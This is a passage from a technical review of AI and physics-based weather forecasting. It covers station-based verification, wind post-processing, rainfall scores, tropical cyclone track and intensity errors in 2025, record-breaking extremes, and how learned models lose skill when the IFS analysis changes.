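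Google kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the model on airport stations from this group throughout 2024. *WeatherNext 3* reports that, at short lead times, the model's CRPS for two-metre temperature was up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's and up to 30% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, which was not trained on station data. The gain over the IFS was similar for humidity.

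These two figures give a rough idea of where the gain came from. If the IFS's score is 1, WeatherNext 3 scores 0.6 and WeatherNext 2 scores 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86, assuming both maxima occur at about the same lead time. That makes WeatherNext 2 14% better than the IFS, close to AIFS's gain. The remaining improvement, from 0.86 to 0.6, came from what WeatherNext 3 added, mainly station training and a finer grid. The wind results support this reading, because WeatherNext 3 did not train on station winds and its gain in wind was only about 5% at short lead times.

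The IFS has also improved since most of these forecasts were made. If Cycle 49r1's 11% gain at day 1 in the northern winter applied here, the 40% lead would shrink to about 33%.

More importantly, Google adjusted the IFS forecasts for height before comparing them with WeatherNext 3, but did no other post-processing. *WeatherNext 3* acknowledges that weather services have long used station records to correct model output, a practice that dates back to at least the early 1970s. At a station with a long record, much of the 40% advantage might disappear if the IFS forecast were corrected in this way.

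Building the correction into the model still has advantages. It removes a separate step and lets the correction use everything the network has computed about the weather, not just the final temperature. The correction also works where there is no station. The model did only a few percent better at stations it had trained on than at new ones, whereas many post-processing methods work only at the stations used to fit them. But the new stations were mostly in well-observed regions. In places such as the Andes and Himalayas, early versions had strong biases, which Google reduced by adding artificial stations with temperatures taken from the analysis.

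Nested-EAGLE, an experimental model from NOAA, shows how much a correction of this kind can inflate a gain measured in days. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (Smith, Pope and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a global model with a 6 km grid over the contiguous United States and a much coarser grid elsewhere. It was trained on data from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model with a 3 km grid that forecasts up to two days ahead, for the United States, and on data from the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's physics-based global model, for the rest of the world.

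Over a year of tests against observations, Nested-EAGLE's one-day forecasts of two-metre temperature and ten-metre wind in the United States led the GFS by about 78 hours. At one day per decade, that would be more than thirty years of progress. But the two models had comparable skill at 500 hPa, so Nested-EAGLE could not predict the large-scale weather pattern any further ahead than the GFS could.

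The gain came from the HRRR analysis, which was 30% more accurate than the GFS analysis for ten-metre wind and 48% more accurate for two-metre temperature. To test whether the HRRR data helped through training or as a starting state, Smith and colleagues started the trained model, Nested-EAGLE, from the GFS analysis alone. Its wind error fell to the usual level within the first six-hour step. Its temperature error took slightly longer, partly because the two analyses use different terrain heights. A version trained only on GFS data, but started with HRRR data over the United States, lost the benefit almost immediately. The benefit therefore came from training, in which Nested-EAGLE learned to remove the GFS's errors near the ground.

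In Europe, where the model's only training data came from the GFS, it did no better than the version trained without the HRRR. The corrections it learned from the HRRR, a good regional analysis, did not transfer to another continent.

### Wind, and what remains after post-processing

The published wind results for AIFS appear to conflict. ECMWF's advisers noted in October 2025 that AIFS forecast ten-metre wind better than the IFS, especially over Europe. But Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that the IFS ensemble was clearly better at stations around the world.

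In a comparison at 9,246 stations, raw ten-metre wind forecasts from the first operational version of AIFS ENS had a CRPS about 4% higher (worse) than those from the IFS ensemble of Cycle 49r1 at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. The error of the ensemble median was about 3% higher. The forecasts ran from July to November 2025, but the scores cover only 13 September to 30 November because the post-processing needed the earlier weeks as training data.

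| Comparison at stations | Forecast type | Period | AIFS's wind forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of AIFS ENS | ensemble | February–September 2024 | better in the north and tropics, worse in the south |
| ECMWF scorecard | ensemble | about a year from March 2024 | worse |
| ECMWF's 2025 evaluation | single | to mid-2025 | better, especially in Europe |
| Kocsis and Baran | ensemble | September–November 2025 | 4% worse |

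Most of the conflict disappears when single forecasts and ensembles are considered separately. The wind comparison in the evaluation that the advisers reviewed covered AIFS Single, not AIFS ENS. The evaluation also used RMSE, which favors AIFS Single's smoother forecasts. For ensembles, ECMWF's own scorecard shows that the IFS is better at stations, as Kocsis and Baran also found.

The developers' favourable result is harder to explain, though Kocsis and Baran point out that it covers a different period and set of stations. The IFS had also changed with Cycle 49r1, which lowered the ensemble's CRPS for ten-metre wind in the northern winter by 12% at day 1 and 6% at day 10. That improvement could turn a small AIFS lead into a deficit.

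Much of that improvement came from greater spread between the ensemble members near the ground. Wind at a station varies more than wind averaged over a grid cell, so an ensemble of grid-cell values tends to be too narrow when scored against station readings. Widening it lowers the CRPS even if the forecast contains no more information about the weather. Kocsis and Baran found that both ensembles were much too narrow, the AIFS more so than the IFS.

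ECMWF later decided that it had widened the spread of its wind forecasts too far, because some ensemble members were giving rather extreme scenarios. It reduced the spread in Cycle 50r1, which replaced Cycle 49r1 in May 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that the ensemble's CRPS for wind became 1–3% worse outside the tropics, partly because of the reduced spread, although the ensemble average improved by about 1%. AIFS ENS moved to version 2 on the same day, so the 4% gap is between two systems that ECMWF has since replaced.

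Post-processing corrects both the spread and the average error. In the more successful of two methods that Kocsis and Baran tried, the corrected forecast is a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed cannot be negative. Its centre μ and width σ depend on the ensemble's average f̄ and variance S²:

μ = a + b² f̄ and σ² = c² + d² S².

They chose a, b, c and d separately for each station and lead time, by minimising the CRPS over the previous 60 days. At a sheltered station, for example, a might be 0.5 and b² 0.6, so an ensemble average of 5 m/s becomes 3.5 m/s. If c² is 1.5 and d² is 0.75, an ensemble variance of 1 becomes 2.25, so the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5 m/s.

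This removed most of the difference between the two systems. The IFS kept a small but statistically significant lead up to day 4 and again at day 15. AIFS was slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly. The other method, which predicts each part of the probability range separately, gave similar results with a slightly larger IFS advantage.

Local bias and spread therefore accounted for most of the raw gap. Before correction, both ensembles did worse than a forecast made from the station's 50 most recent wind readings, but the corrected ensembles beat it significantly up to day 11.

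The result also suggests that AIFS ENS's upper-air lead has limited value for forecasting wind at a particular site. With local errors corrected, a better forecast of the large-scale pattern should have improved wind forecasts from about day 5, but any gain was too small to detect in eleven weeks. One reason may be that station winds are noisy, so the error is already high on the first day and grows relatively little afterwards.

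Kocsis and Baran believe they are the first to study post-processed forecasts from AIFS ENS. An equivalent test for temperature would show how much of AIFS's 10–15% lead is new information. More of the lead might remain after post-processing than for wind, because temperature at the ground depends more on the air above later in the forecast, and AIFS predicts that air better.

### Rain

AIFS's lead in medium-range rain forecasts is about 10%, or half a day to a day, which equals five to ten years of progress at one day per decade. Cycle 49r1 improved the skill of rain forecasts by only 0.5–1%. When checked against station measurements, the first version of AIFS ENS was better for daily rainfall in the first half of its fifteen-day range, but ECMWF did not report an improvement for the second half.

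*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that a simple change substantially improved the rain forecasts of AIFS Single. The change added limits that prevent negative rain and keep the rain from showers below the total.

An average rain score can hide differences between light and heavy rain. Cycle 50r1 made the IFS ensemble's overall CRPS for rain slightly worse because it forecast light rain too often, but it improved forecasts for daily totals above 10 mm. A user worried about flooding would therefore prefer the new version.

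The choice of observations matters just as much. Google scored WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts for 2024 against three sources of observations. At short lead times, the forecasts had a lower CRPS than those of the IFS ensemble and WeatherNext 2, but the size of the difference varied greatly between sources.

| Observations | Coverage | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG, a satellite-based estimate | global | up to 60% |
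| Radar, adjusted with rain gauges | contiguous United States | up to 30% |
| Rain gauges | uneven, over land | up to 10% |

WeatherNext 3 was trained on IMERG, so the 60% is not an independent result. The radar and gauge figures are better evidence, but they cannot be compared directly with each other because the radar test used six-hour totals and the gauge test used 24-hour totals. In July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat AIFS ENS v2 by a substantial margin at rain gauges, and AIFS ENS performed strongly against the IFS ensemble.

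WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts improved most near the boundary between rain and no rain. Google tested thresholds only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare for reliable scores. The gains held for rain averaged over larger areas, which matters for river flooding.

Nested-EAGLE shows how a learned model can do well with light rain and badly with heavy rain. Smith and colleagues compared 1,426 of its forecasts with a detailed rainfall record for the United States, using the fractions skill score:

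FSS = 1 − Σ (p_f − p_o)² / Σ (p_f² + p_o²).

Here p_f is the share of grid cells around each point where the forecast rain exceeds a chosen threshold, and p_o is the same share for the observed rain. A perfect forecast scores 1. Placing a storm slightly off lowers the score only a little, because the score compares neighbourhoods instead of single cells. But if the threshold is 10 mm and the forecast never exceeds 8 mm, p_f is zero everywhere and the score is 0, even if the storm is in the right place.

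The learned model Nested-EAGLE predicted rain amounts less well than the HRRR, the physics-based model that supplied its training data. This was true at 6, 24 and 48 hours ahead for every threshold except the lowest, 1–2 mm in six hours. Smith and colleagues attribute the poorer rain forecasts to training on squared error, which blurs storms and lowers their peaks.

A repeat of the comparison used a threshold based on each model's own range of rain amounts, such as the wettest few percent of cells in each map. This removes the penalty for forecasting peaks that are too low. On this test, Nested-EAGLE was level with the HRRR at six hours and better than all the other models after that, because its storms were in the right places, though too weak.

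The result is consistent with AIFS's 10% gain, which is over the 9 km IFS at longer range, when the position of the whole weather system matters more. The HRRR has a 3 km grid and forecasts only the first two days, when detail about individual storms is still predictable. Smith and colleagues suggest training future versions on the CRPS, as ECMWF and Google do for their ensembles. That should reduce the blurring, but a six-hour time step and a 6 km grid would still be too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms.

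## Tropical cyclones and record-breaking extremes

Nested-EAGLE put rainstorms in the right places but made them too weak. General-purpose learned models do the same with tropical cyclones. AIFS Single, for example, forecasts a cyclone's position better than the IFS does, but its strength much worse. WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google model that also learns from records of past storms, forecasts both well. The IFS forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the learned models of 2023 did.

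### Why position is easier to forecast than strength

Forecasters score a cyclone track forecast by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, usually in nautical miles (1.85 km each). They score an intensity forecast by the error in the storm's strongest sustained wind, in knots (0.51 m/s each). A tropical storm becomes a hurricane, or a typhoon in the western Pacific, when that wind reaches 64 knots.

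The winds that carry a cyclone along belong to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, which learned models forecast especially well. The storm's intensity depends on the exchange of heat and moisture near its core, where the wind often peaks within a few tens of kilometres of the centre. As Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains, forecasters have therefore relied on coarse global models for the track and finer regional models for the intensity.

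On AIFS's 31 km grid, only a few points fall within a tropical cyclone's core, so the model can't represent the storm's strongest winds. ERA5 has the same grid spacing, so the storms in the training data were already too weak. Training on squared error weakens the forecast storms further. If the typical position error is 50 km, which is realistic one day ahead, the earlier calculation for waves shows that the squared error is lowest when a feature with a wavelength of 200 km is forecast at only 29% of its true strength.

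Results from ECMWF fit this explanation. Haiden and colleagues found that AIFS Single's position forecasts were about half a day ahead of those of the IFS, equal to five years of progress at one day per decade. At the IFS's recent pace, that lead would equal more than five years, since its position errors had not improved relative to ERA5 for several years. In ECMWF's tests from June 2024 to January 2026, IFS Cycle 50r1 improved the ensemble's forecasts of central pressure and maximum wind but left position errors the same.

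For central pressure, the other common measure of a storm's strength, the IFS was more accurate than AIFS Single for about the first four days of the forecast. After that AIFS Single was more accurate, partly because cyclones in the IFS move too slowly and take too long to weaken. By then the IFS cyclones are too intense on average, so a model with weaker storms can have a smaller error.

In the hybrid IFS, only the longest waves follow the learned forecast, so it is a good test of how much the large-scale winds matter. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the hybrid reduced track errors by up to about 50 km, or 12 hours of lead time, while storm intensity stayed close to that of the ordinary IFS. AIFS Single's tracks were only slightly better than the hybrid's, so most of AIFS Single's advantage in predicting storm position comes from the large-scale flow.

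*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) compared AIFS Single's forecasts of maximum wind with observations for 70 storms in 2025. For forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead, the average error was 28.9 knots. Nearly all of this was underestimation, since the forecast winds were on average 28.8 knots too low. With that bias, the model would forecast a 90-knot hurricane as a 61-knot tropical storm.

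### A model trained on recorded storms

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts global weather and individual storms together. Its grid spacing is 28 km, similar to that of AIFS. Besides global weather data, it trained on nearly 5,000 storms from IBTrACS, an international archive of specialists' estimates of each storm's position, strongest wind and size. The model forecasts these quantities alongside its weather maps, so its forecast of a storm's strongest wind can be higher than any wind on the map.

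In Google's test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model gained more than a day of lead time on average for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. A better test came in 2025, when the US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real-time operations. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the model ran live that season under the name FNV3, and the centre's adjusted version has the code GDMI.

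*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored Google's model against other models and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Some of the centre's forecasters co-wrote Google's paper on the model, but the centre scores all models the same way. After the season, it compares each forecast with the "best track", its final reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. It includes only times when every model in the table had a forecast.

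Each run of a global model finishes too late for the official forecast it would ideally inform, so the centre takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. The figures below are for these adjusted forecasts. They exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms, which came before WeatherNext Cyclones was available.

| Track error in 2025 (nautical miles) | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
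|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: WeatherNext Cyclones | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic: IFS | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific: WeatherNext Cyclones | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: IFS | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |

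In the Atlantic, WeatherNext Cyclones was about as accurate three days ahead as the IFS was two days ahead, which supports Google's claim of a one-day lead. By day 5, the two were equally accurate. The lead was larger in the eastern Pacific, where the IFS had an error of 71 miles at three days and WeatherNext Cyclones did not reach that error until about four and a half days.

This comparison favors WeatherNext Cyclones, because its figures are for an ensemble average and those for the IFS are for a single forecast. In the Atlantic, the ensemble average of the American GFS had 13% less error than its single forecast at day 2 and 22% less at day 3. If averaging helped the IFS equally, WeatherNext Cyclones' lead would shrink to about 16 hours at day 2 and 7 hours at day 3. The GFS had a poor Atlantic season, so averaging may have helped it more than it would help the IFS. In the eastern Pacific,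 averaging reduced the GFS's error by only 1% at day 3, so the same adjustment would leave WeatherNext Cyclones' lead there at well over a day.

A comparison of ensemble averages in an earlier season also favours learned models. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) tested a learned ensemble called ASTRA on 106 cyclones from 2020. At day 5, its average position error was 146 km smaller than the IFS ensemble's and similar to GenCast's. But the IFS ensemble of 2020 had twice the grid spacing of today's.

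One year has too few storms for precise figures. The Atlantic results come from 103 forecasts at day 3 and 59 at day 5, many of them made only six hours apart for the same storm.

### Against the centre's own record

WeatherNext Cyclones' lead over the official forecasts was smaller. Its three-day track error was 18% lower in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the eastern Pacific. At five days, its error was slightly higher in the Atlantic but 22% lower in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasters had access to AI models during the season, so their forecasts may already include some of the benefit of those models.

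Past rates of improvement give an idea of how many years of progress these margins represent. The centre's one- to three-day track errors in the Atlantic have fallen by about 75% over roughly two decades, or nearly 7% a year. At that rate, an 18% reduction takes three years. In the eastern Pacific, the same errors have fallen by 60–70% since 1990, or about 3% a year, so a 14% reduction takes five years. The model's largest lead over the official forecasts was at four days in the eastern Pacific, where its error was 27% lower. Errors at that range have roughly halved since 2001, so a 27% reduction takes about eleven years.

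Progress had already slowed in the eastern Pacific before 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the five-year average of track errors had levelled off in recent years, and so had skill relative to a simple baseline that predicts a storm's path from its recent motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. The baseline's errors rise and fall with the difficulty of the season, much like those of ECMWF's ERA5 forecasts.

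In 2025, the official forecasts set accuracy records there at every lead time from one to five days. The three-day error averaged 54.3 miles, 32% less than in 2020–24. The storms were easier to predict, as the baseline's error fell by 12%, but the ratio of official error to baseline error still fell by 23%. AI guidance may have contributed, but one good season does not show that the plateau has ended.

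The Atlantic had no such plateau. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that the official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, the year before the centre began using AI models in real time. In 2025 the three-day error was 85.2 miles, 5% below the 2020–24 average, and the forecasts set no new records. The official track forecasts therefore do not yet show a break in the Atlantic trend.

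### Intensity, and what a cheap correction can do

The 2025 Atlantic season was unusually hard for intensity forecasts. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest on the scale, and official forecasts made 60 hours or more ahead had errors around 40–50% larger than in the previous five years. The simple baseline's errors rose by up to 90%, so the storms themselves probably explain the increase. WeatherNext Cyclones did about as well as the official forecasts in the Atlantic and slightly worse in the eastern Pacific.

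| Intensity error in 2025 (knots) | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic: WeatherNext Cyclones | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Atlantic: HAFS-A, a regional hurricane model | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Atlantic: IFS | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Atlantic: simple baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
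| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific: WeatherNext Cyclones | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific: HAFS-A | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Eastern Pacific: IFS | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Eastern Pacific: simple baseline | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |

The IFS is a poor benchmark for intensity because it did little or no better than the simple baseline. HAFS-A, a physics-based model built for hurricanes, is a stronger benchmark. WeatherNext Cyclones beat it in both basins for the first three days, but HAFS-A was clearly better at days 4 and 5 in the eastern Pacific. Gains in hours of lead time mean less for intensity than for track because intensity errors grow slowly after the second day, so a 3-knot difference at day 2 in the Atlantic converts to more than 30 hours.

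It was surprising that a model with a 28 km grid could forecast intensity at all. Google DeepMind calls the reason an open research question and reports that a version with a 111 km grid also does well. One plausible explanation is that a storm's future strength depends heavily on its current strength and surroundings, including humidity and the change of wind with height. A coarse grid can represent those surroundings even if it cannot show the storm's core.

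AIFS-TC, a correction for AIFS Single, supports this explanation. Allen and colleagues took AIFS forecasts for storms from 2016 to 2024 and trained two kinds of model to predict the error in intensity. The inputs included the forecast weather around the storm, its forecast track and what forecasters knew about the storm at the start. One model combines many decision trees, and the other is a neural network that detects spatial patterns. Their outputs are averaged, with 60% weight on the trees and 40% on the network, and the result is added to the AIFS forecast as a correction in knots.

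On the storms of 2025, this correction reduced the average wind error of AIFS from 28.9 to 10.8 knots. The average error of WeatherNext Cyclones was 10.2 knots, which was not significantly different statistically. The correction works because the original error is so consistent and because the AIFS forecast contains useful information about the storm's surroundings. It does not improve how AIFS simulates the core. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under the direction of one scientist.

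Wang, Chen and Luo (2026), in *TC-Next*, tried something similar with WeatherNext Cyclones. Their model estimates a storm's position and strength from ordinary weather maps and infrared satellite images. Using WeatherNext Cyclones' maps for the 2025 western Pacific season, it had a lower average intensity error than WeatherNext Cyclones' own storm forecasts at every lead time from 6 to 24 hours. Some of the gain came from the satellite images, so the result does not show how much information the maps alone contain.

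Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day, remains hard for every system to forecast. Allen and colleagues compared forecasts of such cases in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025.

| Forecast | Average error (knots) | Average bias (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | 71.1 | −71.1 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 23.8 | −23.0 |
| AIFS-TC | 20.9 | −19.5 |
| Official forecast | 20.1 | −19.7 |

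The last three do not differ significantly. Google DeepMind says its model helped the centre forecast the rapid intensification of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, and warn people in advance. According to Allen and colleagues, every system they compared still underestimated the storm's peak. Google has since increased the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members to include more of the rare cases in which a storm strengthens quickly.

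*WeatherNext 3* reports smaller gains from the next generation. The new model's track and intensity errors for 2024 storms were slightly but consistently lower than those of WeatherNext 2, which forecasts cyclones about as well as WeatherNext Cyclones. However, its ensembles were more often too narrow, possibly because its larger network had fit the limited set of past storms too closely.

### Records in heat, cold and wind

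The training data include many intense cyclones, but by definition they contain no example as extreme as a record-breaking event for that place and time of year. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution IFS forecast, on such events.

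Each ERA5 grid cell had separate heat, cold and wind records for each calendar month. For example, a January 2020 temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than any January temperature in that cell from 1979 to 2017, the models' training period. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of separate events is smaller than 249,087. Not all of the records are dangerous, because a record for January may be a mild day by July's standards. In a stable climate, heat and cold records would be about equally common. The five-to-one ratio of heat to cold records shows how often a warming climate takes a model beyond its training data.

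Across all weather in 2020 over land outside Antarctica, the learned models generally did better than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower RMSE at almost all lead times, with its largest advantage in the first few days. The pattern was the same in 2018 for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather; FuXi forecasts for that year were not available.

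The learned models forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. HRES's temperature errors stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it underestimated extreme winds only slightly.

Selecting cases by their outcome can make good forecasts look bad, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that on certain days the best possible forecast from the available information is 30 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and the record is 34 °C. The temperature will beat the record on about 2% of those days and average 34.7 °C when it does, so the best possible forecast will be 4.7 °C too low on average on the record days. Adding 3 °C to every forecast would reduce that error to 1.7 °C, but would raise the RMSE over all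 the days from 2 °C to 3.6 °C.

The same effect exaggerates the weak bias in the rapid intensification results, because those cases were also selected by what the storms later did. It could also favour HRES over the learned models, whose smoother forecasts reach extreme values less often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. They also compared how many records each model correctly predicted with how many of its predicted records were false alarms. HRES had the better balance for all three types of record.

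Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a failure to extrapolate. A neural network learns from the range of weather in its training data, while the equations in a physics-based model still apply outside that range. Smoothing would also make forecasts of extremes too mild, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because smoothing increases with lead time and the gap was largest at short range.

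The three models date from 2023 and produce single forecasts. AIFS ENS and WeatherNext are trained on the CRPS, which reduces smoothing but does not add unprecedented weather to the training data. Zhang and colleagues expect such models to have similar trouble with records, though they did not test any. They suggest adding simulated extremes from physics-based models to the training data. GraphCast did predict the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

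### Newer models on less extreme events

More recent tests cover events that are severe but not unprecedented. AIFS ENS has fewer large temperature errors than the IFS ensemble in winter, as described above. Polichtchouk and colleagues tested the hybrid IFS on extremes with a score that avoids the forecaster's dilemma. For high values, it is

twMAE = average of |max(f, t) − max(o, t)|,

where f is the forecast, o is the observation and t is the threshold. If t is 35 °C, a forecast of 38 °C scores 2 when the temperature reaches 36 °C and 3 when it reaches only 30 °C. The score therefore penalises false alarms as well as missed extremes, and ignores errors when both values are below the threshold.

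Compared with the ordinary IFS, the hybrid reduced errors for temperatures above 35 °C and below −10 °C by up to 9%, with the largest gains over flat land. For daily rain of at least 30 mm, it was up to 5% better in hills and mountains in summer but slightly worse in winter, though the winter difference was not statistically significant. Forecasts of strong winds improved a little at longer range. The wind threshold was only 8 m/s, which stations exceed about 1% of the time, so this result provides little evidence about destructive storms.

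Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland and Britain on 24 January 2025, is a better example of those. Magnusson compared forecasts made two days ahead. AIFS Single placed the strongest winds more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based IFS did, and both forecast a minimum pressure of about 935–940 hPa. But winds peaked at only 33 m/s in AIFS Single, against 46 m/s in the IFS. The force of wind on a building rises with the square of the wind speed, so winds of 33 m/s exert only about half the force of winds of 46 m/s.

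AIFS Single forecast the storm's depth and location well, but not its narrow band of extreme wind. It also underestimated Storm Amy's strongest winds over western Scotland in October 2025, in a forecast made nearly five days ahead.

Learned models do not underestimate every kind of extreme. Magnusson also examined Storm Boris, which severely flooded central Europe in September 2024. AIFS Single predicted very extreme three-day rainfall there, although its map was too smooth to show local differences. Boris's heavy rain covered a much larger area than Éowyn's strongest winds, so a coarse, smooth forecast could capture much of it.

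## Why a learned model's lead shrinks unless it is retrained

Pangu-Weather led the IFS by 10 to 15 hours on forecasts for 2018. By 2025 it was slightly behind, although its weights had not changed. Haiden and colleagues report that learned models' lead over physics-based forecasts tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain the models on more recent analyses.

A learned model that isn't retrained can lose its lead for three reasons. The physics-based IFS improves with each upgrade. The IFS also produces the analysis that the learned model starts from each day, so an upgrade can give the model starting states unlike those it trained on. And as the climate warms, the weather becomes less like that of the training years.

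### The IFS catches up

Pangu-Weather's original lead equalled only four to six years of progress at the old rate, so ordinary improvement in the IFS could explain all of the lead's decline. The comparison is rough because the 2018 test started Pangu-Weather from ERA5, while ECMWF's daily runs started it from the operational analysis, which it had never trained on. That difference may account for some of the decline.

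Improvements to the IFS forecast model narrow the gap because they help only the IFS. A more accurate analysis, by contrast, should help both forecasts, since both start from it. If the IFS improved at the old rate of one day per decade and all of the progress came from its forecast model, a lead of one-third of a day would last a little over three years.

In October 2025, ECMWF's advisers noted that the skill of AIFS and several other learned models had fallen slightly over twelve months. Their assessment, which Haiden and Chevallier reprint, gives no cause. The weather may have been harder to predict, since persistence forecasts for the northern hemisphere also did worse around that time. Another possible cause is the Cycle 49r1 upgrade, which changed the analysis in November 2024 and would have affected all the learned models at once.

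### When the analysis changes

A changed analysis had already caused errors in AIFS Single's forecasts soon after the model became operational. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes an episode called "rain pox", in which the model forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. A new IFS cycle had changed the soil moisture in the analysis. Rain makes soil wet, but AIFS had learned to treat soil moisture as a cause of rain, so the unfamiliar values led to forecasts of physically unrealistic rain. ECMWF fixed the problems in the analysis and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture errors, which also improved its scores slightly.

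The problem extends beyond soil moisture. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that even modest differences between the starting state and the training data can worsen forecasts, and the errors may grow with lead time.

Cycle 50r1, introduced on 12 May 2026, was a larger test. According to ECMWF, the upgrade brought new ocean and sea ice models, closer coupling of ocean and atmosphere in the assimilation, and greater use of two-metre temperature readings. Chevallier and colleagues report that surface forecasts from the single IFS run generally improved by 1–4% when checked against weather stations.

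Before the switch, ECMWF tested how the new analysis would affect five learned models, and *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports the results. ECMWF ran each model from both the old analysis and a trial version of the new one for two months from 21 January 2026. It scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis they started from, and surface forecasts against weather station observations.

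| Model | Training data | Effect of the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5 only | neutral |
| FourCastNet (Nvidia) | ERA5 only | neutral |
| GraphCast | ERA5, then fine-tuned | worse |
| Aurora | several datasets, then fine-tuned | worse |
| AIFS Single 1.1 | ERA5, then fine-tuned | worse |

All three models that lost skill had gone through fine-tuning. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is essential for the best forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet had never adapted to the operational analysis, so changes to it affected them less. This suggests that Pangu-Weather fell behind mainly because the IFS improved, though the test covers only one upgrade.

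The new analysis raised the errors of AIFS version 1 in two-metre temperature by up to 20%, according to Clare and colleagues. AIFS's error on this variable had been 10–15% lower than that of the IFS, or 0.85 to 0.90 times as large. A 20% increase brings that ratio to between 1.02 and 1.08, so where the full increase applied, this single upgrade would have eliminated AIFS's lead even without any improvement in the IFS. The average loss was smaller, since 20% is the maximum.

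A change of analysis does not always do lasting harm to a learned model's forecasts. Nested-EAGLE recovered quickly when Smith and colleagues started it from the GFS analysis alone, but it had been trained on GFS data for most of the world, whereas AIFS version 1 had not been trained on any data from Cycle 50r1.

### Retraining AIFS for the new cycle

To prepare AIFS version 2, ECMWF used about five months of trial analyses from early versions of Cycle 50r1, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. ECMWF tried adding a final round of training on the trial analyses alone, but the model either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn how the new analysis behaves, depending on how strongly each training step adjusted the weights. Mixing the trial analyses with several years of operational ones worked better, and ECMWF used this method for version 2.

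ECMWF had to upgrade AIFS on the same day as the IFS. ECMWF explains that the first version of AIFS ENS also did worse with the new analysis, so keeping it in service would have given users poorer forecasts.

Version 2 of AIFS Single beat version 1.1 when both used the new analysis. Compared with the forecasts users had before, which came from version 1.1 and the old analysis, version 2 was better on most scores for the first five days, but between January and March 2026 its errors in Arctic two-metre temperature were up to 30% larger.

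Before the launch, Clare and colleagues described the remaining Arctic loss as small. The 30% is a local maximum, and part of it may come from the change in the analysis the forecasts are scored against. At Arctic weather stations, AIFS ENS version 2 still generally forecast temperature better than the upgraded IFS ensemble.

The Arctic problem shows that the choice of trial months matters. Cycle 50r1 represents snow on sea ice in a new way, which changes the air temperature just above the ice. The trial data included only one winter month, so AIFS had few examples to learn from. ECMWF plans to train version 3 on a longer period that covers more of the year.

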